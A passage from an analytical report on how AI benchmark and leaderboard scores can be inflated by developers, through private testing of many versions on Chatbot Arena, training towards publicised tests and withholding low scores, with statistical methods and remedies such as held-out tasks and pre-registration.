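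Training towards a known test raises the score on that test more than it raises ability elsewhere. Developers can only start once they know the test, and they can collect more material like it every year. This practice is therefore the most likely of the four to make scores on a single benchmark rise faster.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of testing many versions concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. On this website people type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings *R* with the Bradley–Terry model:

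$$P(j \text{ beats } k) = \sigma(R_j - R_k)$$

This is the IRT equation with a rival model in place of a question. After rescaling, a 100-point lead means about a 64% chance of winning a vote.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies could test several unreleased versions anonymously and withdraw any they did not want. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

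The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of the company's models less often than its rivals.

In a test of how much a second submission can help, two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals extend about 20 points in each direction, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap probably reflects both chance and real differences.

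They also simulated the gain from picking the best of many versions of a model, but their paper gives two inconsistent figures: about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary, and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text.

#### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. The operators say that the original simulation only drew numbers from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread, which determined the result. Their own simulation showed a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. They add that the bias fades as new votes arrive after release, and that their published policy had described testing unreleased models since March 2024.

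A rough calculation supports the operators' figure. Against evenly matched rivals, a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 equally good versions should be rated about 2.2 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. With 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, the standard error is about 11 points, and the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions would be rated about 22 points too high.

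Eleven points would still be worth about four places on a crowded leaderboard. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model won 58% of its votes against the model in 20th place. That corresponds to a lead of about 56 points, or about 3 points per place.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note by the operators, distinguishes luck from real differences between versions. If a company tries ten versions and releases the one that people really prefer, its rating is accurate, and the operators see helping it choose as part of a benchmark's job. This is a fair point about the released model's score, but Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks it leaves out the main problem. A company that can quietly retract its other scores has a strong incentive to game the system, and the public never learns how good its typical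 version is.

The argument also assumes that the company releases the version it tested. In April 2025, according to Willison, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the Llama 4 version listed there to appeal to human voters. They then added the publicly available version to the site.

#### What has changed since

The site has adopted some of the changes Singh and colleagues recommended. LMArena (2025) published a revised policy in September 2025, and Arena (2026) updated it on 30 April 2026.

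| Recommendation | Policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no retraction | Companies may still withdraw unreleased models, and they receive the results privately. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Companies may test several versions, subject to the site's capacity. |
| Show all models at fair rates | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with more exposure for new and leading ones. |
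| List the models that the site has removed | The site keeps a public list of retired models. |

The policy also marks the score of any model that had a private test as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. The operators had first promised this mark only for companies that tested more than ten versions at once. The policy addresses luck in the published score, but outsiders still do not know how many versions each company tried.

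Private tests also let companies collect the requests that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. When they trained a model on increasing amounts of such data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited gains on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a poor guide to real votes because it has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge. The experiment still shows that training towards a test can raise one score without much effect on others.

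### Tests that developers publicise and tests they do not

If developers train for the tests they advertise, their models should look better on those tests than on others. Ho and colleagues checked this with their combined index. They counted a benchmark as publicised if any of eight large developers had ever reported a score on it. SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath met this criterion, while WeirdML and GeoBench did not.

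The analysis used only benchmarks from 2024 or later to keep the two groups similar in difficulty, which left 9 publicised benchmarks and the 10 others with the most scores. It fitted the index to each group separately and compared the resulting ability estimates. Both fits need a common anchor to fix the scale, so the analysis repeated the comparison with each benchmark in turn as the anchor.

Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the publicised tests, which equals about 2.9 points on the public ECI scale, or two to three months of progress. The gap is not statistically significant. When the benchmarks were split at random 100 times for each anchor, the probability of a gap at least as large ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor, with an average of 0.22.

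The test has limited power. If the gaps from random splits follow a bell curve, the observed gap would have had to reach roughly 0.20 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to be significant. The test could therefore miss a real effect of two or three months.

The formula imposes a more basic limit. Suppose training towards a publicised test helps every model as much as 0.3 extra units of ability would. A test with a difficulty of 2.0 would then produce the same scores as an ordinary test with a difficulty of 1.7, so the fit would treat it as an easier test and leave the models' abilities unchanged. Similarly, a benefit proportional to ability would show up as a steeper fitted slope for the test. Using a publicised test as the anchor does not help, because the anchor belongs to both groups.

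The comparison can therefore detect only advantages that some models have over others of similar ability, for example if only large developers train for a test. It cannot rule out a general inflation of scores that steepens the trend on publicised tests. It also gives one average for all models, so it does not show whether the gap is larger for recent ones.

### METR's public and private tasks

METR can make a clearer comparison because it keeps most of its tasks secret. Its January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, and it has published the descriptions and solutions for 34 of them, asking that no one train on them. Excluding those 34 has little effect on most models' 50% horizons but cuts Claude Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to about 7. The 80% horizons shift more, and many recent models do somewhat worse without the public tasks.

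METR traced the fall to RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks that are all public. Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% on four of them. Claude Opus 4.6 had success rates of 100% on three of those four and 86% on the other.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR notes that RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, and that Claude Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on similar tasks in Anthropic's own tests. METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a model's horizon.

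That reading is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it. Every RE-Bench task is public, so removing the public tasks also removes a whole type of work. A model's score would drop whether it had seen the answers or was good at optimisation. METR could distinguish the two by writing new private tasks of the same type.

Removing the public tasks changes only one point much, but that point is near the end of the series. If GPT-5's horizon stays near three hours without those tasks, the doubling time between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rises from about 90 days to about 145.

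Developers can also learn which subjects a benchmark covers even when its tasks are secret. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in METR's first suite took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving. Published descriptions show that most tasks of this length involve cybersecurity contests or machine learning. A developer could buy or generate similar exercises, and one or two extra successes would noticeably raise its model's measured time horizon.

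The post does not accuse anyone of doing this on purpose, since developers have commercial reasons to work on the same skills. A commenter who co-wrote METR's original paper disagreed with some of the post's claims but agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks are among the main reasons people misread the measure. Comparing scores on public and private tasks would not reveal this kind of training, because the training would raise both.

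### Developers' scores and independent reruns

Rerunning a developer's test is the most direct check on a published score. Epoch AI's runs of GPQA Diamond agreed with most developers' figures, but that is weak evidence about tests where the harness matters more.

Scores typically vary by 1 to 3 points between runs. If a developer runs a test five times and publishes the best result, its score would be about 1 to 3.5 points higher on average than a single rerun. A different harness can change a score by more than that in either direction, so a gap for one model is not enough to show selective reporting. Averaging over many models reduces this noise. If the gaps between developers' and independent scores vary by 5 points from model to model, the average over 30 models has a standard error of 0.9 points, small enough to detect a bias of 2 or 3 points.

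Many studies of frontier models have to mix verified and unverified scores. Amin flagged unverified scores and excluded them from a core set of 23 models. The correlation between coding and science scores was 0.65 in that set and 0.72 among all 34 models. The core set also excludes duplicate settings of the same model, so the difference cannot be attributed to unverified scores.

The delay before a rerun can create a false change in the trend. If the last three of Epoch AI's 13 reasoning records were still developers' figures, each 2 points too high, the slope of the trend line would rise from 14.2 to 15.3 points a year. The slope would fall back when independent scores replaced those figures, and an analyst who compared the two estimates might report a slowdown.

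### Scores that are missing because they are low

Statisticians classify missing data by the reason for the gap. If a tester skips a benchmark because a server failed, the score is *missing completely at random*, and the remaining scores are a fair sample. If nobody runs MMLU on a new model because the test is old, the score is *missing at random*. Despite its name, this term means that information the analyst has, such as the release date, explains the gap. Item response theory can often handle both cases by skipping the empty cells. If a developer withholds a score because it is disappointing, the score is *missing not at random*, and skipping the cell makes the model look better than it is.

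#### Selection models

A selection model adds an equation for the decision to publish. In the standard version, which the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s, a developer publishes a score when its inclination to do so passes a threshold, and that inclination is correlated with the score itself. If both follow a bell curve, then

$$\text{average published score} = \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(c)}{\Phi(c)}$$

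Here *μ* is the true average, *σ* is the spread of scores around it, and *ρ* is the correlation between the score and the inclination to publish. The developer publishes a share *Φ(c)* of the scores, and *φ(c)* is the height of the bell curve at *c*.

Suppose that *σ* is 5 points and *ρ* is 0.6. If a developer publishes 70% of its scores, their average is 1.5 points too high. If it publishes only 40% three years later, the average is 2.9 points too high. The drop in the share published has added almost half a point a year to the slope, although the developer's attitude towards bad results has not changed.

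An analyst who knew *ρ* could subtract the excess. To estimate *ρ*, the analyst needs a variable that affects whether a developer publishes a score but not the score itself. One candidate is whether a rival has just published a score on the same test, which makes an omission more conspicuous. But the rival's announcement might also prompt the developer to train for that test. Without such a variable, the estimate depends almost entirely on assuming a bell curve, which analysts can't check against unpublished scores.

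#### Bounds

Bounding an average takes fewer assumptions than estimating it. If a developer publishes seven of ten scores and those seven average 60%, the average of all ten is between 42% (if the missing scores are all 0%) and 72% (if they are all 100%). If the missing scores average no higher than the published ones, the upper limit falls to 60%.

Bounds on an average score are wide when each missing score could be anything from 0 to 100. Even the trimmed table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled is only 23.3% full, which would leave a gap of almost 77 points between the lower and upper bounds. Useful bounds therefore need an assumption about how far a withheld score is likely to be from the published ones.

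Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden versions a developer could have tested before its lead over a rival stopped being convincing. They do not estimate how many it actually tested.

The answer depends on how similar the versions are, since 27 near-copies offer fewer chances of a lucky score than 27 unrelated models. Let *z* be the published lead divided by its standard error, *k* the number of hidden versions and *r* the correlation between their leads over the rival. If none of the versions is really better than the rival, the probability of a lead of at least *z* is at most

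$$p = E_X\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z - \sqrt{r}\,X}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)^k\,\right]$$

where *X* is the luck that all the versions share and *E* the average over its possible values. For a given *X*, the term with the power *k* is the probability that every version stays below *z*. The lead remains convincing as long as *p* is below 5%.

Yang and Chen applied their formula to the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the top model led its rival by 2.61 standard errors. A simple rule that works for any degree of similarity between versions is to multiply the chance of a false alarm by the number of versions tried. Under that rule, the lead remains statistically significant with up to 11 hidden versions. Under their formula, the limit is 13 to 17, given the similarities they measured in public model families. For the lead to remain significant with 27 versions, the number Meta tested on Chatbot Arena,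 the versions' scores would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for errors in the other inputs.

Nobody outside the company can observe that correlation, and it is hard to estimate even for public models. In one family of related models, answers to individual questions had a correlation of 0.90, but overall scores had a correlation of only 0.46. The leaderboard gives each test equal weight, so GSM8K, which has only 1,319 questions, accounted for 91% of the random variation in the overall score. When Yang and Chen allowed whole subjects within the larger MMLU test to vary together, the correlation rose to 0.92.

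Most leads on the leaderboard were too small for hidden testing to matter. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different providers, 391 were within sampling error even before any correction.

### Preventing the problem

If an independent evaluator runs the same tests on every model, developers don't choose the benchmarks. Epoch AI comes close to this with its 13 in-house benchmarks, but it still sees only the models that companies release. Evaluators can also report selectively themselves, for instance by keeping only the best result from several settings.

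Held-out tasks, which testers keep secret, make it harder to train for particular questions. Dave and colleagues studied them in a simulated market of AI companies, customers and regulators, where each company learns which skills the benchmarks reward and invests accordingly. Keeping the questions and the weight given to each skill secret narrowed the gap between benchmark scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which skills the hidden weights rewarded. The model is stylised, but the result is a reason to check how a secret test is put together, since secrecy alone does not make it representative.

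Keeping test tasks secret also doesn't remove the effect of luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that ranking models by score favours those that got lucky, even if every model takes a held-out test exactly once.

Arenas could use a different remedy against lucky scores. Hays and colleagues proved that a company can gain by openly entering several copies of one model, because each copy gets its own votes and so another chance at a high rating. Under their proposed rule, each company ranks its own models in advance. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved receive the lowest of their ratings. For example, if a company ranks copy A above copy B, and the votes give A 1,050 and B 1,070, both receive 1,050, so the company gains nothing from B's lucky score. The possible gain from any other strategy shrinks as the number of votes grows. But the rule covers only models that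 enter the public ranking, so a company could still test models privately and withdraw the losers.

Registering tests in advance, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, would deal with the withdrawn scores. Before the first run, a developer would file the list of benchmarks, the settings, the number of model versions and the rule for choosing among them, and would later have to account for every entry. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask for the number of candidates and a record of how the developer fixed that set before seeing any results. They warn that declaring a number does not prove that the developer kept to it.

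Even a partial register would help analysts interpret trends. If developers disclosed how many benchmarks and model versions they tested for each release, but not the withheld scores, analysts could see whether the share of results being published was shrinking. They could then estimate how much of the trend in scores came from selective reporting.
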